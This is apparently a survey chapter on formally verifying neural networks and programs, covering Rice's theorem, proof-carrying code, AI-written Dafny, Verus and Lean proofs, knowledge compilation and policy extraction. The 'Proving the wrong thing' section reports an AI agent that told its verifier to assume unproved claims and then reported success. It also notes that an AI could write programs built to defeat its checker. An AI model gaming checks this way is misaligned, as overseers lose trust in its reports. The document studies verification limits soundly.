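The furthest attempts on language models concern GPT-2, released in 2019. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse its 124-million-parameter version from input to output, which they believe nobody had done before. They allow small changes to the numbers that represent each token, up to only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the analysis covers no sentence except the original. The end-to-end results are also weaker than a full proof because they rely on a sampled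 estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor. On a version with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases at about 45 minutes per example, while attacks found no violation in 91%.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They verify GPT-2's layers separately, using a region around sampled paraphrases for each layer. These results could be combined into a proof about the whole model only if each region contained every output that the previous layer can produce. In one of their examples, the region is about five times too small. Even better verifiers might not be able to prove the desired property, because it may be false. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of their tests.

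Narrower claims are easier to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies a model of GPT-2's size, partly by replacing some attention heads with programs, and verifies a small circuit that closes quotation marks. The result covers a specified set of 1,280 prompts.

The competition problems closest to chatbot safety involve two small classifiers, one that detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that detects medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and 30 of these numbers are the classifier's input. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around a sentence's paraphrases. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding violations in the other 662. However, a violation may be at a point that no real sentence produces, and a proof covers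 only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters. It doesn't show that the language model will place a new paraphrase inside the box, or that the chatbot will respond appropriately.

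## Programs

A neural network verifier may take far too long, but it has a finite number of cases to check. A program with no limit on how long it can loop may have infinitely many cases, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it can violate a given property. People still prove that particular programs are correct, and since 2025 AI systems have greatly reduced the work needed for such proofs.

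### Rice's theorem

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program D always decided this correctly. Someone could then write a program G that reads the text of any program, uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When G is given its own text, it loops forever if D's answer is that G stops, and it stops if D's answer is that G loops. D is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

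Suppose a program is forbidden to delete a certain file. For any computation C that never touches the file, we can write a program that runs C and then deletes the file. This program deletes the file if and only if C stops, so a verifier that could always recognise programs that never delete the file would solve the halting problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and misbehaves if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is only a few lines long, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is an open problem.

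Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Suppose that the silent program, which loops forever without output, has the property. (If it doesn't, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Some other program q lacks the property. For any computation C, we can write a program that runs C with its output hidden and then behaves like q. If C never stops, this program behaves like the silent one and has the property. If C stops, the program behaves like q and lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

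The theorem covers only properties that depend on what a program computes. An algorithm can easily decide other properties, such as whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines or whether it stops within 1,000 steps on a given input. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem does not in general settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable. The theorem also does not rule out verifying individual programs. For example, anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" never deletes a file.

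### What watching a program can confirm

A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every program that has it and never outputs "yes" for one that lacks it. The procedure may run forever on programs that lack the property. Halting is confirmable because we can run the program and wait for it to stop. If never halting were also confirmable, we could run both procedures side by side to solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable. A property is decidable exactly when both it and its opposite are confirmable.

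Pérez-Acle uses this to study a gatekeeper who decides which programs may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook of permitted programs and one of forbidden programs, and a machine must be able to check the evidence for every entry in finite time. Such a rulebook can match a category of programs exactly only if membership of the category is confirmable.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
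|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes, by running the program | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Nobody can always confirm a leak, even though the two reports might differ in their first word. Suppose a program publishes "0" at once when it receives the first secret, but runs C before publishing "0" when it receives the second. The program leaks if and only if C never stops. An observer who sees "0" in one run and nothing in the other can't tell whether the second report is late or will never come. Nobody can always confirm compliance either, because a program that runs C and then publishes its secret complies if and only if C never stops.

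The proof for the last row uses two similar programs. When the first receives request number n, it runs C for n steps. If C has stopped by then, the program loops forever; otherwise, it answers. It therefore answers every request if and only if C never stops. The second program runs C to the end before answering anything, so it breaks the rule if and only if C never stops.

Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events is enough to establish compliance. Such a record can establish that a program writes a log entry when it starts, but not that it never deletes the file, because the program might delete the file at its next step.

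For any correct rulebook of safe programs, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rulebook misses. The program searches for valid evidence that the rulebook covers it, and deletes the file if it finds any. A correct rulebook can't contain such evidence, because the program would then be unsafe. The program therefore searches forever and never deletes anything. Its text is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure. Adding the program to the rulebook creates a new rulebook, which misses another program of the same kind.

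### Time limits

If every program has to stop after T steps, each of these rules becomes decidable for a given set of requests, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right, even one that reads the program's text instead of running it, needs close to T steps on some programs, up to a constant factor on an ordinary computer model. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any answer that arrives well before the limit is wrong. Such a program can be short, because its text only has to grow with the number of digits in T. A limit of a trillion steps adds about 40 bits.

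Pérez-Acle built these programs for eight checkers and tried limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was always right. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched its text for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

Random programs are much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6% were unsafe. For the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, and running each for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Running each for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. At least in this sample, the difficulty therefore comes from programs written to defeat the checker. But random programs are not much like real software, and an AI system that knows how its checker works could write programs to defeat it.

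The test for confidentiality wrongly rejected up to 0.4% of compliant programs, however long it ran. Each of these programs publishes the same endless report in both runs but at different speeds, so the two reports always differ in length when the test stops.

### Restricting the language

The simplest restriction is to ban loops, recursion and function calls, so that each line runs at most once. An input that makes the program misbehave is then short evidence of a violation, so deciding whether any input causes one is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a program that reads the variables, tests each clause in turn, and deletes the file if they all hold. Deciding whether such a program is safe is therefore coNP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks, which are also programs without loops.

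Allowing loops but limiting the program to m bits of memory makes the question PSPACE-complete. Such a program has at most $2^m$ possible states, or $2^{8192}$ for one kilobyte of memory. If it reads no input, it has either stopped or repeated a state after $2^m$ steps. A verifier can run it for that many steps using little more than 2m bits, which hold the current state and a step counter. If the program keeps reading new input, the verifier can guess the input piece by piece, as it does for state space models.

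Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right about such programs must itself use roughly m bits of memory or more. It is not known whether the checker also needs exponential time. The time-limit theorem doesn't settle this, because the program that defeats the checker has to run it, which may take more than m bits.

Other languages place no limit on memory but guarantee that every program stops, which makes the halting problem trivial. One way to guarantee this is to allow only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they begin.

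### Does guaranteed halting make behaviour decidable?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that if a class of AI systems always halts, its other non-trivial properties, including alignment, become decidable too. This is true for a single input, where a verifier can run the system and inspect the result, but false for properties that cover infinitely many inputs.

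A program can receive a number n, run C for n steps, and delete the file if C has stopped by then, or otherwise end without doing anything. This program halts on every input, and a language with only fixed-length loops can express it. Yet some input makes it delete the file if and only if C eventually stops, so no algorithm can answer the safety question for all programs of this kind. The Goldbach program also has a halting version, which receives n and tests only the nth even number.

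If programs are guaranteed to halt, every request gets a report, so a verifier can confirm any leak by running the program with both secrets and comparing the two reports. But it is still impossible in general to confirm that a program never leaks on any of infinitely many inputs.

The detailed argument of Melo and colleagues concerns a neural network whose input has exactly L bits. A verifier can finish checking all $2^L$ inputs because the input length is fixed and the network halts on each input. Melo and colleagues also suggest a counter that stops an AI agent after a fixed number of steps. This also makes it possible to check every case, because a program that always stops within T steps can read only a limited amount of input. Requiring only that a program eventually halts is a weaker condition, since the number of steps may grow without limit as the input grows.

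| Programs | Does the program avoid the forbidden act on every input? |
|---|---|
| No loops, recursion or function calls | coNP-complete |
| At most m bits of memory | PSPACE-complete |
| Stop within T steps, with T in unary | coNP-complete |
| Stop within T steps, with T in binary | Complete for the complement of NEXP |
| Always halt, on inputs of any length | Undecidable, but violations are confirmable |
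| Arbitrary | Undecidable, but violations are confirmable |

### Refusing what nobody has proved

A system that decides which programs may run rarely has to judge every program, because it can refuse any that it can't verify. The Linux kernel does this with small extension programs written in a format called eBPF. Its verifier rejects some safe programs, which developers then have to rewrite.

For some rules, the rewriting is automatic. If a machine can detect a forbidden act when a program attempts it, we can change the program to stop just before the act. The new program is safe whatever the original does, and it behaves identically to the original if the original was safe. Melo and colleagues propose a similar method for AI outputs, in which a judging program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default.

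*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that send emails or change databases. The agent's code can only request such actions, and a separate component checks each request against a policy. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that check, because a request is data rather than a program. McCann, who works for a company that builds such systems, acknowledges that this enforces the policy but doesn't show that the policy is right. The component would also have to recognise a harmful request, which is hard if the harm lies in what an email reveals.

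Many important properties, such as "the program sorts any list correctly", are not about single recognisable acts. For these, the program's author can supply a proof with the program. This is called proof-carrying code. A small checker validates the proof, and the gatekeeper refuses any program without one.

The following program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. It starts with $i = 0$ and $total = 0$. While $i$ is less than n, it increases $i$ by 1 and then adds $i$ to $total$. The specification says that the final total is $n(n+1)/2$ for every n. No number of tests establishes this, but a loop invariant does. An invariant is a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop, and here it is

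$$total = \frac{i(i+1)}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad i \le n.$$

At the start, both sides of the equation are 0. If the equation holds before a pass, it holds afterwards, because

$$\frac{i(i+1)}{2} + (i+1) = \frac{(i+1)(i+2)}{2}.$$

The loop body runs only when $i$ is less than $n$, so $i$ never exceeds $n$. When the loop ends, $i$ equals $n$, which gives the required total, so a few lines of algebra prove the result for infinitely many inputs.

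Checking a proof that a program is safe is mechanical, but finding the invariant it relies on can take insight. A proof checker only compares each step with fixed rules, so it always finishes, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. An algorithm can search for a proof by testing every possible text, but it will run forever if no proof exists. If it has found nothing after a week, nobody knows whether the program is unsafe, has a proof the search hasn't reached, or is safe but has no proof in the formal system being used.

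### What AI systems can prove about programs

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to a single cause, the need to write proofs by hand. AI systems now write many of these proofs. They mostly use Dafny (a language with a built-in verifier), Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) and Lean (which checks explicit proofs). Dafny and Verus fill in routine proof steps if the author supplies hints such as loop invariants.

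In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (September 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs of correctness. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. For *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,006 competitive-programming problems and tested models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs. In May 2026, the best model wrote correct code for 98% of the problems and correct specifications for 57%. Given the code and the specification, it found a Verus proof for 14%.

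Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported proofs for every problem in the benchmark. They translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. The two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier models had one attempt each, whereas Opus 5.5 could run Lean any number of times and revise its proofs. Success also depended heavily on the model. On a sample of ten theorems, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on every attempt, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at most settings.

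Xie and colleagues discarded any problem that they couldn't verify within about 40 minutes. Every program in the benchmark therefore has a proof that is fairly easy to find, which makes success more likely.

AI agents have also verified larger systems. Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, generated databases that run across several computers, and proofs that they stay consistent. Their method satisfied all seven specifications they tried, while ordinary coding agents satisfied two. Each took an average of 6.8 hours with their method, which they estimate is 200 times faster than experts, and cost $106. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes how one researcher spent five weeks directing AI agents that built a chain of verified components, from an application through a compiler to a processor design, without anyone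 reviewing the proofs.

The most demanding example is an operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching, down to individual processor instructions. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One of the resulting theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. This doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything, because the proofs cover only what the system must never do.

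People still did much of the thinking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents good at completing proofs but poor at inventing useful abstractions and planning arguments about processes that run at the same time. Several times, an agent spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to the goal, until the researchers stopped it and stated the goal more precisely.

Proof search has become easier outside software too. For example, AI agents have produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages.

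### Proving the wrong thing

A valid proof shows only that a program meets its specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method for generating verified code and ran it on a standard set of programming exercises. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no statement of what the output should be, so the verifier had checked only properties such as whether the program terminates. With a stricter method, which requires every program to refer to a separate specification, 11–15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. For example, if a specification for finding the largest number in a list required only that the answer is not negative, a program that always returns 0 would satisfy it.

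Specifications are harder to write for everyday software than for exercises. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real problems in open-source projects and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the problems. About a quarter of its fixes that passed every test were still wrong on some input. Giving the model a correct specification raised its success rate from 85% to 95%, but asking it to write its own did not help. Only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit, and most of the others left part of the required behaviour unspecified. Ma and colleagues point out that no proof can establish that a specification matches what people meant.

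*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote at the company secunet. The verifier proved 49,280 claims about the collection, and Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than comparable verification by hand. In one module, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded, because nobody had specified the formula. The mistake was discovered when the module exchanged its first encrypted message with independently written software. For most of the collection, the proofs rule out crashes and similar errors but don't show that the code computes the right thing. They also assume that the compiler is correct, and they don't show whether the time a computation takes reveals a secret.

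AI agents that write proofs add a further risk, because they may change what is being proved to get a proof accepted. In an early version of one module, Philipp's agent told the verifier to assume the claims it couldn't prove, and reported success. Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered late in their project that their theorem about surviving power failures was empty, because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk every time. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read that far. They still have to read the theorem statements, even though they no longer need to read the proofs.

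### What cheaper proofs leave unchanged

An AI system that searches for proofs is itself a program, so the theorems apply to it. If it approves only programs that it has validly proved safe, there is some safe program it will never approve. This matters little when the author can choose a different program for the same job. As proofs become easier to produce, whoever approves software can require them for more kinds of software, and authors must then find programs that can be proved safe.

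The xv6 kernel is an encouraging example for verifying programs that already exist, because its developers didn't write it to be verified and it needed few changes apart from bug fixes. But they designed it in parts with understandable purposes, and the proof is structured around those parts. The kernel is also small. Its proof has about 240 lines for every line of code, and at the same ratio a program of a million lines would need a proof of 240 million lines.

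Training produces a different kind of program, a neural network whose individual units nobody designed, so there may be no intended invariant for a proof to use. A search that needs less computation will find a short proof sooner if one exists, but the network limits how short a proof can be.

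## What easily checked model classes give up

A developer could replace a network that is hard to verify with a model from a class that is easy to verify. A decision tree can in principle compute the same function as any network with yes/no features, because it can test every feature on every path and store the right answer at each leaf. However, the developer gives up compactness, because for some functions the smallest tree is exponentially larger than the smallest network.

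### An odd number of features

A decision tree needs $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 leaves to compute the function that returns yes if an odd number of 20 features are on. A list of if-then rules for the answer yes still needs 524,288 rules, because each rule has to mention every feature.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only 20 units. If $s$ is the number of features that are on, the network can compute

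$$\max(0, s) - 2\max(0, s-1) + 2\max(0, s-2) - \dots - 2\max(0, s-19),$$

which is 0 when $s$ is even and 1 when it is odd.

An ordered binary decision diagram, which tests the features in the same order on every path, needs 39 decision nodes. It is about as compact as the network, but a program can check it in one pass. Sharing repeated parts can therefore make a model much smaller while keeping it easy to check.

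Rules can also share parts if we name intermediate concepts. *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation* (Kautz and Selman, 1996) gives the example of rules that classify someone as a cognitive scientist if, in each of three fields, the person either works in the field or reads a certain author. Writing a rule for every combination takes $2^3 = 8$ rules. If we instead define a "computer science buff" as anyone who works in computer science or reads its author, and do the same for the other two fields, we need only seven rules, two to define each concept and one to combine them. With 20 fields, we would need 1,048,576 rules without these concepts and 41 with them.

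The size of an ordered decision diagram can depend on the order in which it tests its inputs. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) uses the example of checking whether two strings of bits are equal. For 20-bit strings, the diagram needs 60 decision nodes if it tests the first bit of each string, then the second bit of each, and so on. If it tests all of one string before the other, it needs a separate branch for every possible value of the first string, which takes the total to more than three million nodes.

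### Why no checkable class can replace every network

Some functions have small neural networks but no small decision diagrams, whatever order the diagrams test features in. Darwiche and Marquis cite a function that tests whether a graph contains a special kind of clique, with one yes/no feature for each possible edge. A cubic number of rules defines the function, and a ReLU network can implement each rule with one unit. But whether or not P = NP, every free binary decision diagram for it is exponentially large, and so is every decision tree, since a tree is a free diagram without shared nodes.

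Could some other class be both compact and easy to check? Let "easy to check" mean that a program can fix some of a model's features and decide in polynomial time whether any setting of the rest gives a yes. Suppose we could also translate every ReLU network in polynomial time into an equivalent model from such a class. We could then solve 3-SAT as follows:

1. For each clause, take the unit $\max(0, 1 - a - b - c)$ from the section on ReLU networks, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the values of the literals. The network answers yes if the total is below ½, which means that no clause fails.
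2. Translate the network into the class that is easy to check.
3. Check whether the translated model ever answers yes.

Each step takes polynomial time, so P would equal NP. This version of the network works for yes/no inputs. For real-valued inputs, Wurm's clause-counting network can replace it, because no fractional input scores higher than the yes/no input it rounds to.

A developer might still accept a slow translation, because it has to happen only once and the developer can then check the result as often as necessary. The argument above does not rule out that every network has a small, checkable equivalent that is merely hard to find.

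Kautz and Selman's paper contains a construction that makes this unlikely too. They prove their result for logical theories, but the idea carries over to networks. Take $n$ variables and write down every possible clause of three literals on them. Give each clause an extra yes/no feature, called a guard here, that switches it on or off. In the network, the unit for a clause with guard $g$ computes

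$$\max(0,\ g - a - b - c),$$

which is 1 only if the guard is on and the clause fails. For 100 variables, this takes 1,293,600 units. The number is large but grows only as the cube of $n$.

This one network covers every 3-SAT formula on $n$ variables. To test a formula, we switch on the guards of its clauses, switch off the rest, and ask whether any setting of the $n$ variables makes the network output yes. With three variables, there are eight guarded clauses. Switching on three of them gives the satisfiable formula from the first section, and switching on all eight gives the unsatisfiable one.

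Now suppose the network has an equivalent of polynomial size that is easy to check. Finding it for $n = 100$ might take centuries, but anyone could then use it to decide every 3-SAT formula on 100 variables quickly. Complexity theorists call such help "advice", meaning a string of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the input. Advice can encode answers that no algorithm could compute, but few experts believe that it would make NP-complete problems easy. *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (Cadoli, Donini et al., 2011) cites a theorem of Karp and Lipton that if it did, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

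This is because advice would let us swap quantifiers. Take a statement of the form "for every $y$ there is a $z$ that works". If advice made NP-complete problems easy, a small circuit could compute a suitable $z$ from any $y$. The statement would then be equivalent to "there is a small circuit such that, for every $y$, the $z$ it computes works". Questions that begin with "for all" would turn into questions that begin with "there is", and the higher levels of the hierarchy would add nothing.

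So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no class of models is both easy to check and compact enough to replace every ReLU network. This doesn't rule out a compact, easily checked model for a particular task. For credit scoring, a bank doesn't need a universal 3-SAT solver like the guarded network, and the function it does need may well have a small diagram, as the odd-number function does.

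The replacement may not have to be exact either. Kautz and Selman compile a logical theory into two simpler ones. The looser one is true wherever the original is, and the stricter one is true only where the original is. If the looser one is false throughout a region, so is the original, which means it works like a relaxation. For hard random formulas with 200 variables, computing the two bounds took about an hour, and the bounds then settled about 83% of random questions about two variables. With an exact solver handling the rest, 1,000 questions then took 55 seconds, compared with 12,962 seconds for the solver alone.

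### What each restriction buys

Darwiche and Marquis compare more than a dozen ways of writing down yes/no functions. For each one, they ask how compact it is and which of eight queries a program can answer in polynomial time. The table shows part of their map. It starts with circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates, with NOT applied only to single features. Each row adds a restriction to the row above, and for some functions each makes the smallest representation more than polynomially larger. (In the first two rows, this assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.)

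| Form | Added restriction | Queries that become easy |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable circuits | The parts of an AND share no features | With some features fixed, can the answer be yes? List all inputs with a yes |
| Deterministic decomposable circuits | No two parts of an OR are ever true together | With some features fixed, is the answer always yes? Count the inputs with a yes |
| Free binary decision diagrams | Every OR is a test of one feature | None |
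| Ordered diagrams | Every path tests the features in the same order | Do two diagrams compute the same function? |
| Ordered diagrams with a prescribed order | All diagrams use the same order | Does a yes from one diagram guarantee a yes from the other? |
| List of all inputs with a yes | No nesting | None |

The restriction in the first row does the most to make checking possible. If the parts of an AND share no features, a program can satisfy each part separately and combine the solutions. The hardness proofs for tree ensembles and ReLU networks rely on parts that do share features.

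A less compact form isn't always easier to check. Free diagrams can be exponentially larger than deterministic decomposable circuits, yet they make none of the eight queries easier. Darwiche and Marquis therefore recommend listing the queries an application needs and then choosing the most compact form that supports all of them. Someone who only has to prove that a model never outputs yes in a given region can stop at the first row.

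Darwiche and Marquis's map also distinguishes how easily people can read a form from how easily it can be checked, two properties that discussions of interpretable models tend to conflate. People can read and write lists of clauses fairly easily, but deciding whether such a list is satisfiable is NP-complete. Darwiche and Marquis point out that the most powerful of the checkable forms are not suitable for people to write or interpret directly.

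*Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) adds nearest-neighbour classifiers to the map. These store labelled examples and give each new input the label of the closest one. When some features are fixed, a program can quickly decide whether such a classifier can still output yes, and whether it always does. But no polynomial-time algorithm can rewrite the classifier with those features fixed as another nearest-neighbour classifier, and the paper concludes that this makes the form a poor target for compilation.

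### Networks compiled into diagrams

In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) translated small image classifiers into exact equivalents that are easy to check. Their networks distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white 16 × 16-pixel images. Every unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so the network is a function of yes/no features.

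They first turn each unit into an ordered diagram that reads the unit's inputs one by one and tracks the running total. If the weights are whole numbers, the diagram needs at most about $nW$ nodes, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $W$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Each extra decimal digit of precision makes $W$ ten times larger. Shi and colleagues also tested this step on single units with 256 inputs, trained to tell 0 from 1. The units were about 97.8% accurate with weights rounded to one digit and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts to compile the units ran out of memory.

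In a binarised network, every weight is +1 or −1, so precision isn't a problem. A decision diagram for a unit with 784 inputs needs at most 307,720 nodes, because there are at most $k$ possible totals before it reads input number $k$. *BDD4BNN* (2021) uses decision diagrams to analyse such networks. Combining the units is harder. Joining two diagrams with $s$ and $t$ nodes can take time proportional to $s \times t$, and a long series of joins can take exponential time.

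For the complete networks, Shi and colleagues used sentential decision diagrams, which generalise ordered diagrams and can be exponentially smaller. A network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.7% accuracy became a diagram with 5,900 nodes. Two networks that distinguished 1 from 2 became diagrams with 1,298 and 203 nodes. These networks are small, and the last unit in each reads only nine values.

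The diagrams made it possible to answer questions about all $2^{256}$ possible images. The two networks for telling 1 from 2 had similar accuracies, 98.2% and 96.9%. But across all possible images, flipping the answer took an average of 11.8 pixel changes for the first network and 3.6 for the second. On real test images, the averages were 4.5 and 2.6. Averages over all possible images can be misleading because almost none of those images look like digits.

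The network for distinguishing 0 from 1 outputs 0 whenever three particular pixels are white, whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues used this flaw to draw an image that looks like a 1 but that the network classifies as a 0. Compiling the network into a diagram made the flaw easy to find, but the diagram has the same flaw because it computes the same function.

### What a network can compute if a relaxation must be exact

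A developer can also keep the neural network but require that a quick relaxation gives exact bounds on it. This restricts how the network computes its function. Consider a ramp that is 0 for negative $x$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. Two networks that compute it are

$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - \max(0, x)\bigr).$$

For $x$ between −1 and 2, the true output lies between 0 and 1. Interval bounds give −1 to 2 on the first network and exactly 0 to 1 on the second.

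Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask which functions have at least one network on which a given relaxation is exact for every box of inputs. They consider continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute. For functions of a single input, tighter relaxations allow more:

- Interval bounds can be exact for every function that never falls or never rises, such as the ramp. But Baader and colleagues cite a proof by Mirman and colleagues that no ReLU network for $|x|$ has exact interval bounds.
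- Linear bounds, as in CROWN, can also be exact for every convex function, including $|x|$.
- Relaxations that treat several units jointly can be exact for every function of this kind, using a single hidden layer.

With two inputs, no relaxation that treats units separately can give exact bounds on every box, even for a function as simple as the maximum of $x$ and $y$. A ReLU network can compute this maximum as $y + \max(0, x - y)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the best upper bound on the unit is $(x - y + 1)/2$, so the bound on the output is $(x + y + 1)/2$. This reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network for this function gives exact bounds on every box either. Yet the function is monotone, so two runs of the network give its exact range.

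Joint relaxations remove some of this error, as the cutting plane in the section on practical verifiers did. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves a "universal convex barrier" that extends the known barrier for single-unit relaxations to joint ones. Considering more units together therefore does not by itself make a convex relaxation complete for all ReLU networks.

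These theorems apply only to exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any positive error, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds accurate to within that error. But such a network may be hard to construct, and training may not find it. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could produce more accurate networks if researchers solved the optimisation problems these relaxations cause. The accuracy lost in certified training may therefore be partly a limitation of current methods.

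### Accuracy on tables and images

How much accuracy a simpler class loses depends on the task. Shi and colleagues' single units with two-digit weights told 0 from 1 with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for their convolutional network. A linear model was therefore nearly good enough for this task, and extra compactness brought little benefit.

On tabular data, such as loan applications or medical records, boosted trees are a standard choice and often match the accuracy of neural networks. Replacing a network with an ensemble may then reduce accuracy only slightly, but verifying the ensemble is still NP-hard in the worst case. Accuracy tends to drop when the ensemble is replaced with a model that is guaranteed to be easy to check. A single small tree is usually less accurate than an ensemble, and large-spread forests lost up to ten percentage points of accuracy in the experiments described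 earlier.

The accuracy gap is much larger for photographs. On CIFAR-10, tree ensembles that work directly on the pixels are far less accurate than neural networks. A tree of depth 10 tests at most ten of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and moving the object by a few pixels changes what each test measures. A developer can avoid this problem by training a tree on features extracted by a neural network. The tree is then easy to verify, but a proof about the images has to cover the network as well.

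## Extracting a tree or a program from a trained network

A developer can train a neural network for a task, copy its behaviour into a decision tree or a short program, and then verify and deploy the copy. The developer doesn't have to verify the network, because it is used only to produce the copy. This strategy works only if a small copy performs the task well enough, because for some functions the smallest exact tree is exponentially larger than the network.

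Most research on this strategy concerns policies, which are models that choose an action in each state of a game or a machine. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, build on the idea that networks perform well because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent the same policies. In one task, cart-pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A tree trained without a network to copy scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while a tree copied from a network scored 200 with only one branching test.

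### How VIPER copies a policy

The obvious way to copy a policy is to record the network playing and fit a tree to the recording. But the tree makes small mistakes, which lead it into states that the network never reached and the recording doesn't cover. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, therefore also collects examples from the tree's own games:

1. The network plays a few games, and the program records each state and the network's action.
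2. The program draws a training set from all the recorded states, favouring those where a mistake is costly, and fits a tree to it.
3. The tree plays the next few games. For every state it visits, the program records the action that the network would have taken, and then returns to step 2.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that did best in tests.

The chance of drawing a state $s$ in step 2 is proportional to

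$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a).$$

$V(s)$ is the total future reward if the network plays from state $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is the total if the player first takes action $a$ and the network then continues. The difference between $V(s)$ and the lowest $Q(s, a)$ is how much reward the worst possible action loses. In Pong, this difference is small while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

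Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show that counting how often a copy disagrees with the original is a poor way to judge the copy. A player starts in the middle of a corridor. The best prize is behind a door just before the left end, and a slightly smaller prize is at the right end. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy only at the door but wins nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and wins nearly as much as the best policy.

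The weighting also makes the trees smaller. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score in Atari Pong, while the tree from an older method that weights all disagreements equally needed 7,967.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Robustness at five states | Under 3 s per state |
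| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The player never loses | Under 5 s |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | No proof reported | – |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible.

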